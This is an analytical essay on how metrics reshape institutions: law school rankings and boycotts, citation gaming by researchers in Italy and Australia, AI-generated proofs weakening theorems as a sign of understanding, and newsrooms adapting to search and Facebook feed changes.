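Before the rankings, a law school could make big claims about itself that few applicants could check. In 1990 U.S. News complained that it was easier to compare compact disc players than professional schools. The dean who approved of the metrics said it was now "harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". For a student without lawyers in the family, a crude public comparison may be much better than a brochure. It also lets trustees and state legislators ask why a school's graduates can't find work.

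This defence is stronger for the current formula than for the old one. To rise in the rankings now, a school has to get its graduates through the bar exam and into jobs, which most students would want it to do anyway. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations suggest that competition does less harm under a rule like this.

Deciding what should count remains difficult. Some schools had raised their employment figures by temporarily hiring their own unemployed graduates, so a ranker has good reason to discount jobs that a school pays for. But schools also fund graduates to work as public-interest lawyers. According to Georgetown University, deans objected that U.S. News did not treat these graduates as fully employed. Discounting school-funded jobs can therefore penalise schools for programmes that serve their mission.

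Frye and Ryan name six law schools, including Valparaiso and Whittier, that they believe closed at least partly because of their rank. Another of the six, Indiana Tech, gave $20 million in losses as its reason. The ranking did something useful if those schools were serving students badly, but if they mainly taught students whom the formula undervalued, it removed a kind of school that some people needed. A list of closures isn't enough to tell which happened.

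### Leaving the rankings

In November 2022 Yale Law School said it would stop taking part in the U.S. News rankings, and Harvard soon followed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, said the school had invested in things that made it better but "perversely work to lower our scores". More than 20 law schools eventually said they would stop supplying data, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. They objected that the formula penalized schools whose graduates went into public-interest work and encouraged scholarships based on test scores instead of need. U.S. News revised the formula but said some of the complaints, including those about need-based aid, would take longer to address. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that the changes did not persuade Gerken to return.

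The boycott was not much of a removal test, because the schools gave up very little of the reward. U.S. News kept ranking them, so applicants and employers could still look up their ranks, and the American Bar Association publishes figures on their students' grades and test scores anyway. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows Yale and Stanford sharing first place in each of the next three editions, while Harvard moved between fourth and sixth. Yale lost the top place in the 2026 list, according to AdmissionsConsultants' *The 2026 U.S. News Law School Rankings*.

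The new formula is a slightly better test, because it reduced the reward for high test scores at every school. According to TaxProf Blog's *Preview Of The 2025-26 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2025), the LSAT's weight fell from 12.5 per cent to 5 per cent, and that of undergraduate grades from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A school that had chased scores only for its rank could now relax a little, but the leading schools hardly did. Between 2023 and 2024, the median LSAT scores listed by TaxProf Blog stayed at 174 at Harvard, 173 at Stanford and Columbia, and 172 at Northwestern and New York University. Yale's fell from 175 to 174. Chicago, which had decided to stay in the ranking, also stayed at 173.

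Admissions officers who had internalized the score would behave like this, but so would officers with ordinary reasons to want high scorers. The admissions test still counted for something in the formula. Students who do well on it may also be more likely to pass the bar exam, and bar results now counted for more. Both years also fall after the walkout, so comparing them can't show whether schools had already relaxed their emphasis on scores a little in the first admissions round.

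Scholarships would be a better test, since they were one of the main complaints of the schools that left. But Yale and Harvard were already the only two law schools that gave aid entirely on the basis of need, so they had nothing to reverse. They were also so famous that they risked little by leaving. A middle-ranking school would provide much better evidence of adaptation if it had moved its scholarships towards high scorers, left the ranking, and then moved the money back.

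Colleges and medical schools have also protested the rankings, some giving up more than others. In 2007, 12 colleges refused to complete the U.S. News reputation survey, and 19 elite liberal arts colleges promised not to use their rank in publicity, which was under their own control. Harvard Medical School withdrew from its U.S. News ranking in January 2023, and other medical schools followed.

Universities that leave the global rankings may lose more, because governments also use those lists. *The Role & Rule of Rankings* (Depo, 2024) describes a British visa for graduates of universities in the top 50 of at least two international rankings. Graduates of the University of Wisconsin–Madison qualified in 2020 but not in 2022. Eligibility can also depend on which rankings a government uses, because a university's position can vary widely between them. In 2022 the University of Minnesota was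 44th in the world in the Shanghai ranking, 86th in the Times Higher Education ranking and 186th in the QS ranking.

The University of Zurich announced in 2024 that it would stop sending data to Times Higher Education, and Sorbonne University announced in 2025 that it would do the same from 2026. Times Higher Education leaves out universities that don't supply data, so both give up a published rank, which Yale never did. But the Shanghai ranking still lists both, and the Sorbonne's exit is too recent to have had much effect on whom it hires or what it funds.

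## What did publication and citation counts do to research?

Universities also use metrics to judge researchers. A hiring committee with 200 applications can't read everything the applicants have written, so it looks at how many papers each has published, where the papers appeared and how often other researchers cite them. All three are proxies for quality, and a researcher can improve any of them without doing better work.

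### The h-index and the impact factor

A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 40, 12, 5, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because the fourth paper has fewer than four citations. Another 100 citations to the most cited paper wouldn't change the h-index. One more citation to the fourth paper would raise it to 4, and the researcher could add that citation in their next article.

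The journal impact factor is the average number of citations per article across a whole journal. For 2025, it is the number of citations that year to articles the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of those articles. A journal with 100 articles and 300 citations has an impact factor of 3. If one article received 201 of the citations, the other 99 received one each on average, but their authors can still say they published in a journal with an impact factor of 3.

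*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) describes both measures as deeply embedded in hiring, promotion and funding. Applicants put their h-index on their CVs, where hiring committees and grant reviewers see it. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (McKiernan et al., 2019) studied promotion documents from a sample of American and Canadian universities. Forty per cent of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, and most universities that mentioned it supported its use. The link to money was more direct in China. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) found that universities there paid researchers between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper, depending largely on the journal.

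### What the publication records show

Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for evidence of Goodhart's law in a database of more than 120 million papers published up to 2014. To leave out news items and letters, they limited much of the analysis to about 22 million papers that had a standard identifier and at least five references. They took paper lengths from a second database.

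| | Earlier figure | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a paper | 14.4 pages (1950) | 8.4 pages |
| Average number of authors | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 |
| Papers that cite earlier work by one of their own authors | 3.67% (1950) | 8.29% |

Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, while those who started in 2000 published 4.05. Fire and Guestrin conclude that publication and citation counts have become targets. Shorter papers and longer author lists let researchers put their names on more papers in the same time, and citing their own work raises their citation counts.

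The trends also fit other explanations. The average paper became six pages shorter between 1950 and 2014, but 4.3 pages of that decline had happened by 1990, fifteen years before Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index. Pressure to publish, which is older than the h-index, may have contributed. The average may also have fallen because fields with short papers grew fastest. Author lists may have lengthened because experiments came to need more kinds of expertise.

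Self-citation rose partly because author lists grew longer. Fire and Guestrin count a self-citation whenever the citing and cited papers share any author. When one solo paper cites another, there is one possible match, but when one four-author paper cites another, there are sixteen, so self-citations would increase even if nobody's habits changed. Reference lists also grew. If every paper in a field cites 40 others instead of 20, the average citation count roughly doubles without any of the work improving.

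The share of papers without a citation after five years fell over the period, although Fire and Guestrin suggest that the huge number of papers nobody cites may be a sign of poorer work. They also describe question marks in titles as a kind of academic clickbait, but such punctuation had a correlation of only 0.022 with later citations.

Fire and Guestrin's comparison of fields gives a stronger reason to worry. Among papers published in 2009, the median paper on microRNA, a topic in biology, had 47 citations after five years, while the median paper on ontology in computer science had 2. A university that hires by citation count will tend to hire in fields where papers get the most citations. Fire and Guestrin give the example of a biology department that picks a specialist in epigenetics over one in medical genetics for this reason. Over many appointments, such choices would change what universities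 study, even if each researcher's values stayed the same.

### Australia and Italy change their rules

A policy change gives better evidence than a long trend because we know when it happened. During the 1990s, the Australian government began allocating some university research money by number of publications, with little regard to quality. Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) found that the country's share of papers in a major citation index rose by about 25 per cent in a decade. Australia's ranking for citation impact among 11 wealthy countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed the growing use of publication counts, both in the national formula and inside universities. For years this was a standard example of how paying for quantity damages research.

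In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017), Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and reached the opposite conclusion. Australia published more, and the quality of its research, as measured by citations, rose. They also had trouble finding Butler's decline when they reconstructed the original data. They argued that if the funding had any effect on quality, it was a good one.

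Much of the later argument was about timing. Butler replied that the critics had misunderstood the Australian context. Diana Hicks's comment *What year?* discussed how hard it is to decide when a policy should start to show up in publications. A government may announce a formula years before it pays out, universities may copy it early or late, and papers take time to appear and collect citations. The drop from sixth to tenth place that Butler reported was over by 1993, but publications entered the national formula only around the middle of the decade. The national formula alone can't explain an earlier fall, although previous policies within universities might. Australia is therefore decent evidence that universities produce more of what a government pays for, but it doesn't establish that the extra papers made research worse.

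Italy's rules applied to individuals. From 2012, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor first needed a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates were generally expected to beat the median for professors already at that rank on at least two of three measures: articles, citations and the h-index. The counts included candidates' citations of their own work.

*Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber and colleagues, 2019) followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation rose strongly after the change among those with most to gain, such as assistant and associate professors and people with relatively few citations. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) studied more than 15,000 professors. It adjusted for several other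 causes, including the numbers of co-authors and earlier papers available to cite, and found that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 per cent.

This is much better evidence than a worldwide trend, because the response was larger where the incentive was stronger. The second study found some increase at every rank, including among full professors. They had no further promotion to seek, but they had to meet thresholds to sit on the qualification committees, so they also had a reason to respond. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared Italy with other large research countries and found an unusual rise in the share of citations to Italian papers that came from Italy. They suspect that groups of colleagues were citing each other as well as themselves.

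Almost nobody thinks a paper is better because its author cites it, so Italian researchers probably added these self-citations to raise a number, just as a college handed out sandwich vouchers for one-dollar donations. Italy is a good example of adaptation but provides little evidence about whether scientists' goals changed. A follow-up of professors who had reached the top rank and no longer needed the citations would provide better evidence.

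### Did researchers' idea of good work change?

Interviews and observation in laboratories come closer to answering this question. *Thinking with indicators* (Müller and de Rijcke, 2017) combined three studies of life scientists in Austria and the Netherlands. It found that researchers used the indicators when choosing a project, deciding how to organize it and with whom, and judging when it was finished. They increasingly judged an activity by the papers and impact factors it might yield. They paid less attention to originality, long-term progress and usefulness to society, or redefined them in terms of the indicators.

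A young biologist on a two-year contract may pick a safe project while still thinking the risky one is better science. This is adaptation, and the biologist could explain exactly what they are giving up. Redefinition is more worrying. If researchers come to use "original" to mean "likely to get into a high-impact journal", that would be an example of what Nguyen calls application capture.

*Accounting for Impact?* (Rushforth and de Rijcke, 2015), an ethnographic study of Dutch university medical centres, also found that the impact factor influenced ordinary laboratory decisions, well before any committee evaluated anyone. Neither study could include interviews with the same scientists from before the indicators were introduced. The impact factor has also long been popular in biomedicine, so the results may not carry over to history or mathematics. They are good evidence that researchers use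 the numbers in their thinking, but weaker evidence that they would keep doing so if the numbers no longer affected their careers.

Surveys suggest that many researchers have not fully adopted publication and citation counts as their own measure of good work. Fire and Guestrin cite work by Fong and Wilhite, who analyzed more than 12,000 responses from scholars in 18 disciplines. Most disapproved of manipulating authorship and citations, yet many felt pressured to take part. Others replied that "it is just the way the game is played". But a scientist can despise padded reference lists and still believe that the best work is whatever appears in the journals with the highest impact factors.

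A field's standards can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. A doctoral student who first hears "good paper" used for papers in certain journals may never have had a separate idea of quality to give up.

### Attempts to stop counting

In 2013, scientists, editors and publishers launched the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which asks institutions not to use a journal's impact factor to measure the quality of an individual article, and to say clearly how they judge candidates. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of an agreement that European organizations published in 2022. Its members promise to rely mainly on qualitative judgement and to give up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index. The Chinese government went further in 2020, when two ministries told universities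 to stop paying cash for papers in indexed journals and to judge researchers on a small number of representative works.

*The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, by Huiberts, describes a reformed European hiring process in which each candidate attaches three papers and the committee reads them. Every committee Huiberts sat on worked this way, although usually one member still counted papers until someone mentioned DORA. Only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for used this format. German and Dutch funders also limit how many publications applicants can attach, and the European Research Council allows up to ten.

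Under this format, a fourth weak paper adds nothing once a candidate has three strong ones, so it makes sense for an ambitious researcher to spend longer on each. This doesn't require anyone to care less about their career. As in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, it brings the work that gets rewarded closer to the work that is worth doing, provided the committee reads the papers. If its members only glance at the journal names, they are in effect judging candidates by impact factor again.

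By 2026, the evidence that institutions had signed up to reform was much stronger than the evidence that reform had changed research. Alam still described the old measures as deeply embedded in academic decisions that year. China's removal of a large, specific cash reward should be a good test of reform, but its effect is hard to isolate because the rules arrived in the same months as the pandemic, which closed laboratories and set off a rush of medical papers. Chinese universities also still wanted high positions in the Shanghai ranking, which counts indexed papers, so they still had reason to favour people who wrote them.

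### When a theorem stopped being proof of understanding

Mathematicians had long judged one another by the difficulty of the theorems they had proved, a proxy that no citation database records. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the best jobs in mathematics went to people who proved the hardest theorems, while good definitions earned no credit and explaining things counted against a person. Bessis quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Hardy wrote that decades before the h-index, so administrators' use of metrics did not create this hierarchy.

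Solving famous problems worked as a proxy for understanding because a person could hardly ever solve one without understanding something new. In 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) posted a declaration he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The signers call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, and warn that rapidly mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

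Their complaint differs from the Italian one because nobody had to game anything. Proofs used to be a sign of understanding because only people who understood the mathematics could write them, but now AI can produce them too. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Bryna Kra, who wrote that scarce, difficult theorems had been an effective way to identify deep thought and that "AI has broken this system."

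More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, is already too long for any one mathematician to fully absorb. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) shares the worry about rushed announcements but disputes that aiming AI at famous problems is itself the harm. Anyone with access to the models can now do it, so objecting to the companies won't stop it.

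Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding is more than something mathematicians happen to enjoy, and that it can't be separated from usefulness because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out which answers they need. This is a good reason not to treat mathematics as a service that returns answers on request, but it doesn't show that every proof needs a human who has mastered it.

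The declaration is also a kind of mission statement, so it is weak evidence of what mathematics rewards. If Bessis is right, mathematicians said they valued understanding but hired for theorems, and nobody noticed much difference as long as theorems came with understanding. AI has forced them to say which one they value. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) raises the same problem for theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can and can't do efficiently. Canonne says they urgently need to decide whether their job is to create knowledge, spread it, train students or solve problems for society and industry.

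The organizers of STOC, one of the two leading conferences in that field, had to set new rules before anyone had settled the question. The committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and authors may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

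The previous two conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, but STOC lists 1,665. The total might have been higher without the limit, but the rules didn't bring it back to a number the old system could handle.

A simple model shows why volume matters. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, suppose that reviewers check a fraction q of papers thoroughly and judge the rest by quick impressions. They write r for the size of the errors in those impressions compared with the real differences in quality, both measured as variances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then:

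correlation = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

If reviewers check everything, q is 1 and the correlation is perfect. If a committee receives 1,665 papers but can thoroughly check only 800, q is about 0.48, and the correlation falls to 0.89 with r = 1 and to 0.69 with r = 4. You et al. then add authors who divide their effort between doing sound work and making it look good. As checking becomes rarer, making work look good becomes more rewarding, and past a certain point an author who cares only about the score stops putting effort into sound work. They derive this from assumptions and don't test it on a real conference, but it explains why a committee might care about the number of submissions even if most are correct.

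The video is a new proxy for understanding, and people will learn to look as if they understand. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. A video still seems harder to fake than a paper, and it rewards the ability to explain, which Hardy despised.

Hiring committees face the same problem with higher stakes. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, notes that they have used a journal's prestige as a proxy for a paper's quality, and the paper as a proxy for its author's ability. If journals accept good mathematics whoever or whatever produced it, committees can no longer infer an author's ability from a paper. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce and crediting the human with the rest. But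 the tools keep improving, so the same paper could get its author a job one year and earn almost no credit the next.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty propose that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test how well the candidate understands the works, perhaps through a blackboard talk. Fortnow admits that even before AI, young theorists were publishing many papers that were just good enough to be accepted, and colleagues were counting them. Fortnow also expects problems with any rule that relies on authors' statements about how they used AI, because once committees judge people by those statements, people will write them with the committee in mind.

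If departments adopted the three-work limit, it would be a removal test, which research has rarely had, because a fourth new paper would not improve a candidate's chances. Theorists who published in bulk only to get hired would probably then write fewer and better papers. Any who kept up the old pace might have come to value a long publication list for itself, or they might be trying to satisfy a grant committee that still counts papers.

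## What did search engines and social feeds do to newsrooms?

When search engines first became important to newspapers, many publishers left search to a few specialists. For an early study, *Search engine optimisation in UK news production* (2011), Murray Dick briefly observed a national online publisher in Britain and interviewed search specialists at five other media organizations. Some had a sophisticated approach to SEO, but a lack of time, money or support from managers often held the work back. Search had begun to influence editorial policy in some newsrooms, though Dick also found resistance to letting it drive decisions.

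Newsrooms soon hired more specialists. The New York Times named its first social media editor in 2009, and The Wall Street Journal set up a search team in 2019 (Shen, 2025, *Platforms as Editors*). New job titles are weak evidence that newsrooms' goals changed. Better evidence comes from researchers who spent long periods with journalists and watched how they used audience numbers.

### The same numbers in New York and Paris

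Angèle Christin, who studies communication at Stanford, did four years of fieldwork in American and French web newsrooms. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) draws on more than 100 interviews and compares a web magazine in New York with a news site in Paris, which Christin calls The Notebook and LaPlace. The two newsrooms had similar editorial aims and tracked their readers with the same software.

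Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) reports that Christin found writers in Paris more concerned with clicks than writers in New York, even though the French state subsidizes the news media heavily. In New York, editors watched traffic closely and set targets, but staff writers mostly regarded it as a technical game that had little to do with their worth as journalists. They cared more about what their peers thought. In Paris, editors had mixed feelings about the numbers, while writers were fixated on them. According to The Society Pages, some of the French writers said that high or low figures affected their mood at work or their decisions about what to report.

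The French writers saw clicks as a sign that they were shaping public debate, which they had wanted to do long before anyone could count clicks. The New York writers saw clicks mainly as advertising money, and they considered making money the editors' job. So seeing traffic figures led journalists to want traffic in only one of the two newsrooms.

Christin attributes the contrast to the different histories of journalism in the two countries, but how each newsroom was managed also seems to have mattered. Stiglich's *Book Review* of *Metrics at Work* describes clear roles and central authority at The Notebook, while LaPlace had a loose hierarchy and left journalists to work out for themselves what counted as doing well. Public metrics are more attractive to people whose boss hasn't told them what good work is. In both newsrooms, journalists with insecure contracts or less prestigious subjects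 relied more on traffic to prove their value. With only one main newsroom in each country, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the country.

An episode at LaPlace, described in Christin and Petre's *Making Peace with Metrics* (2020), suggests that many of the French writers weren't captured in Nguyen's sense. A larger media group had bought the site and pressed for more traffic. In December 2012, LaPlace's top editors sent the staff an email entitled "The battle for the audience". A second email said that each writer would receive a monthly summary of their output and that traffic would count in their evaluations. The writers replied together that they wanted to be part of the battle, since the site's survival depended on it. But they refused individual targets and asked for editorial goals "in qualitative and not quantitative terms".

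The LaPlace writers cared about the number as a sign of influence. They noticed when managers began to treat it as the goal, but they lost the argument over it. Most of them left, and the newsroom shrank from fifteen full-time journalists in 2014 to four in 2018.

### Dashboards and how journalists made peace with them

Caitlin Petre, another sociologist of journalism, found a similar contrast within one city. In *The Traffic Factories* (2015), she studied Chartbeat and two of its clients, The New York Times and the blog network Gawker Media. Chartbeat's dashboard shows editors how many people are reading each story at that moment. Gawker displayed its most popular stories on a constantly changing screen called the Big Board, ranked individual writers by traffic in public, and paid bonuses based on how many people visited each site. The Times restricted reporters' access to the figures, and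 its editors, when they used them at all, mainly did so to confirm decisions they had already made.

Gawker's writers found the pressure to attract traffic stressful, but most didn't think it limited their editorial freedom. Some even turned to the traffic figures for reassurance when readers abused them online. They may have come to value traffic while working there, but it's just as plausible that people who hated the idea chose to work elsewhere, because Gawker was famous for its attention to traffic. Petre also found that rankings tended to displace other ways of judging work, even when managers said traffic was only one of several criteria.

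Chartbeat designed its dashboard with journalists' pride in mind. It included features meant to make low-traffic days less discouraging and to give newsrooms something to celebrate. Its main display left out page views, the measure journalists most associated with advertising. One employee told Petre that what mattered was "the feeling that the number produces".

Early studies of web newsrooms found deep suspicion of audience figures, but by the late 2010s this had faded. Christin and Petre put the change down partly to efforts by editors and analytics companies to make the figures acceptable, such as distinguishing "good" measures like reading time from "dumb" ones like page views. The Times and The Guardian also built their own dashboards, and the Times used the paper's typeface for its version. These dashboards showed much the same data as the commercial products but felt less intrusive.

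Editors also liked to point to serious stories that had drawn many readers. A Times editor called a reporter in to see how many people had read a series on the war in Afghanistan. A reporter might learn from such praise that readers want serious work, or that serious work needs high traffic to justify it. We would learn more from how editors treat a good story that hardly anyone reads, or a popular one they consider slight. At one New York web magazine, the homepage editor still applied a standard other than traffic, keeping a hugely popular advice column out of the top position because nobody needed it to be an informed citizen.

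Others defended popular stories as a way to support better ones. In 2012 Gawker's editor assigned a different writer each day solely to attract traffic, so that colleagues had time for more substantial stories. Jill Abramson, who edited the Times from 2011 to 2014, used to joke that all the lighter or more advertiser-friendly material was there to support the Baghdad bureau. An editor who thinks this way has adapted to the need for traffic without changing goals.

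The arrangement works only if owners accept it. In 2019 a private equity firm bought the former Gawker sites, and the new chief executive told editors to expect four times as many page views. When managers told the sports site Deadspin to cover only sport, and fired an editor who resisted, all the editorial staff resigned within days. Its writers had worked under traffic targets for years and had published stories on other subjects partly because they did well, but they still gave up their jobs over the site's purpose. Whoever replaced them would have to work to the owners' standard.

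### Search work

For *Search in the Newsroom* (2025), Trielli contacted 361 people who worked in American newsrooms and published online, and interviewed 18 of them about Google between January and May 2022. Thirteen were reporters and most worked for local outlets. They saw Google as unavoidable. "The front page of Google is the front page of our newspaper," one said, and complained that journalists could no longer decide what went on it.

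Trielli sorts journalists' responses into resistance, relinquishment and renegotiation, though one journalist might show all three. Resistance meant keeping traffic figures from influencing the choice and framing of serious news. One reporter found it "a little distasteful" even to look at how many people had read a story, but admitted that this was old-fashioned.

Relinquishment meant giving up control over part of the output, which some journalists called "search work". Newsrooms produced these stories mainly because people would search for them, and kept them apart from the reporting they took most seriously. One journalist in Trielli's interviews gave the example of a list of the ten best fish fries in a city, and wasn't embarrassed by it, because people do want to know where they are. Serious stories could then have a small audience without anyone treating them as failures.

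This separation resembles the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, except that the newsroom lets the outside measure govern part of its work. The separation could protect serious reporting for a long time. But younger or lower-paid journalists usually do the search work, and they may still apply its standard when they become editors.

Renegotiation is the hardest of the three to interpret. Some journalists had come to see reaching people through Google as part of their public service, because a story can't inform people who never find it. They also pointed out that a good search headline is clear, direct and complete, as any good headline should be. This may be a sensible improvement to an older value, but journalists might say the same things under application capture, as "serving the public" slowly came to mean "being found". One journalist said that if people aren't looking for a story,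 you could argue that "it might not even be worth searching for or working on", but then called such stories important and said they still tried to write them well. That argument is close to the reasoning of the editor who turned down the care-home investigation, but this journalist still recognised that a story can be important even if few people search for it.

Only about one in twenty of the people Trielli contacted took part. Journalists, like deans, also have good reason to present themselves as reluctant. One journalist said they had never made a choice for profit, but assumed Google's executives had. Trielli didn't compare the interviews with what the newsrooms published, so the pattern is better evidence of how journalists understand their position than of what they do.

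### What happened to the headlines

In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Roughly 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia, and the rest from a collection that covers news sites in 20 countries since 2010. They compared these with headlines from Upworthy, a site famous for clickbait, and with the titles of scientific papers.

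News headlines became more like Upworthy's. They grew by about a quarter of a word a year, or roughly five words over two decades. They also became more negative and more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why". In 2000 about half of the headlines in The New York Times were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but the share then fell steeply. These trends appeared in respected papers as well as tabloids, and in nearly every section of the Times, so a shift towards lighter subjects can't fully explain them.

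Nickl and colleagues had no data on clicks for most of these headlines and say they can only speculate about the mechanisms behind the changes. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Journalism*, comes close to saying that editors learned what gets clicks and wrote accordingly. It quotes Nickl describing "a process of cultural selection" in which successful features spread, sometimes without anyone noticing. But headlines might have grown longer even if nobody had measured anything, because print headlines had to fit a column and online ones don't. People also came to write more informally in general.

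More competition doesn't always produce longer titles. The titles of English novels became shorter as the market for them expanded in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nickl and colleagues suggest that a novel's title had to be easy to remember, while a headline only has to hold attention for a moment.

Experiments at Upworthy give much better evidence of how readers respond. The site regularly wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to different visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, by Robertson and colleagues (2023), analysed about 105,000 of these versions, which drew 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it. Since the story was the same and visitors saw headlines at random, the wording must have caused the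 difference.

The effect on any single reader is small. People clicked on about 15 of every 1,000 headlines they saw, and one more negative word added roughly one click per 2,800 views. An editor couldn't detect that by intuition, but a newsroom that tests every headline and keeps the version with the most clicks will drift towards negative words even if nobody there likes them or has noticed the pattern.

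Some habits may have spread without any such reward. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* (Kuiken, Schuth, Spitters and colleagues, 2017), cited by Nickl and colleagues, looked at headlines that journalists had rewritten for online readers. The new headlines were longer, but their length had no effect on the click rate. The journalists seem to have had an idea of how an online headline should look, which they could have picked up from one another.

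Upworthy's history shows how quickly a platform can withdraw a reward. In 2013 its stories spread widely on Facebook, whose ranking favoured posts that attracted many clicks. Facebook then gave more weight to other signs of interest, such as comments, shares and reading time. Upworthy became less visible and its business faltered.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced a much larger change to its feed. It would favour posts from friends, family and groups over those from publishers, and promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". In practice, comments and reshares counted for much more than likes. Publishers lost visibility overall, but a story that started an argument could still reach many people.

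In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the change based on internal Facebook documents. The documents showed that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had complained that the most divisive material was doing best on the platform and that this pressured his staff to make more of it. Facebook's own researchers warned that the new ranking had unhealthy side effects on news and politics. European political parties told the company much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Some parties said it had even led them to alter their policy positions.

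The organizations that complained wanted better treatment from Facebook, and a party that attacks its rivals may be glad to blame an algorithm. But the complaints still show that Peretti and the parties knew what they were doing, disliked it and wanted Facebook to change the incentive, as one would expect from adaptation. Unlike a newspaper that changes its headlines, a party that changes its policies to suit a feed may have to carry them out, even if its leaders privately regret them.

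### A removal test in July 2022

Four years later, on 19 July 2022, Facebook reduced the reward for political content by announcing that it was giving less weight to comments and shares when it ranked political posts. Shen used the announcement to study how newspapers respond to a feed. The study is the closest thing journalism has to a removal test.

Shen compared two headlines for the same article. A newspaper usually writes one for print, where no algorithm ranks it, and another for its website and Facebook page. Shen collected 2.7 million online and 1.8 million print headlines from eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. For most papers, Shen matched the two versions by the first 300 characters of the article.

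Shen measured political slant by scoring phrases on whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used them more, and used a separate language model to score how positive or negative the tone was. On average, online headlines were further left and more negative than print ones, but The Wall Street Journal's were further right online. Since most of the other papers lean left, Shen suggests that newspapers may exaggerate their usual slant online.

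The slant score is crude. The print headline of one New York Times article, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scored 0. The online version, "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", scored −7.17, strongly to the left, though many readers would find "dismantling" more hostile. The score was also the same in both versions for about nine in ten of the roughly 406,000 pairs in which the print and online headlines differed.

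Shen then compared Facebook posts with print headlines just before and after the announcement. The table gives the results for three weeks on either side, based on 3,202 posts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra slant gap for each point of slant in print | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Extra tone gap for each point of tone in print | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Average views per post | about 100,000 | about 73,000 |
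| Engagements per 1,000 views | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The first row shows that the more slanted a print headline was, the more the Facebook post differed from it, and that this tendency weakened by about 43 per cent after the announcement. The changes in tone and in engagement per view were too small to distinguish from chance. Facebook was showing the posts to fewer people, but those who saw them responded much as before, so a sudden change in readers' tastes is unlikely to explain the result. Newspapers posted about as often as before. Shen repeated the analysis for dates when Facebook had announced nothing and found no similar effect.

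But a post can move closer to print without becoming more moderate. Shen also measured how slanted the posts were, regardless of direction. Each point of slant in print went with 0.34 points in the post before the announcement and 0.62 afterwards. Posts about stories with slanted print headlines therefore became more slanted relative to posts about neutral stories, apparently because newspapers were keeping more of the print wording. The method removes any change common to all posts on a given day, so we can't tell from these figures whether newspapers' posts became milder overall.

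Shen explains that rewriting a headline takes effort, and that this effort now brought fewer views. This removal test is good evidence of adaptation because the same newspapers changed their behaviour within weeks of losing part of a reward, while they could still see their figures.

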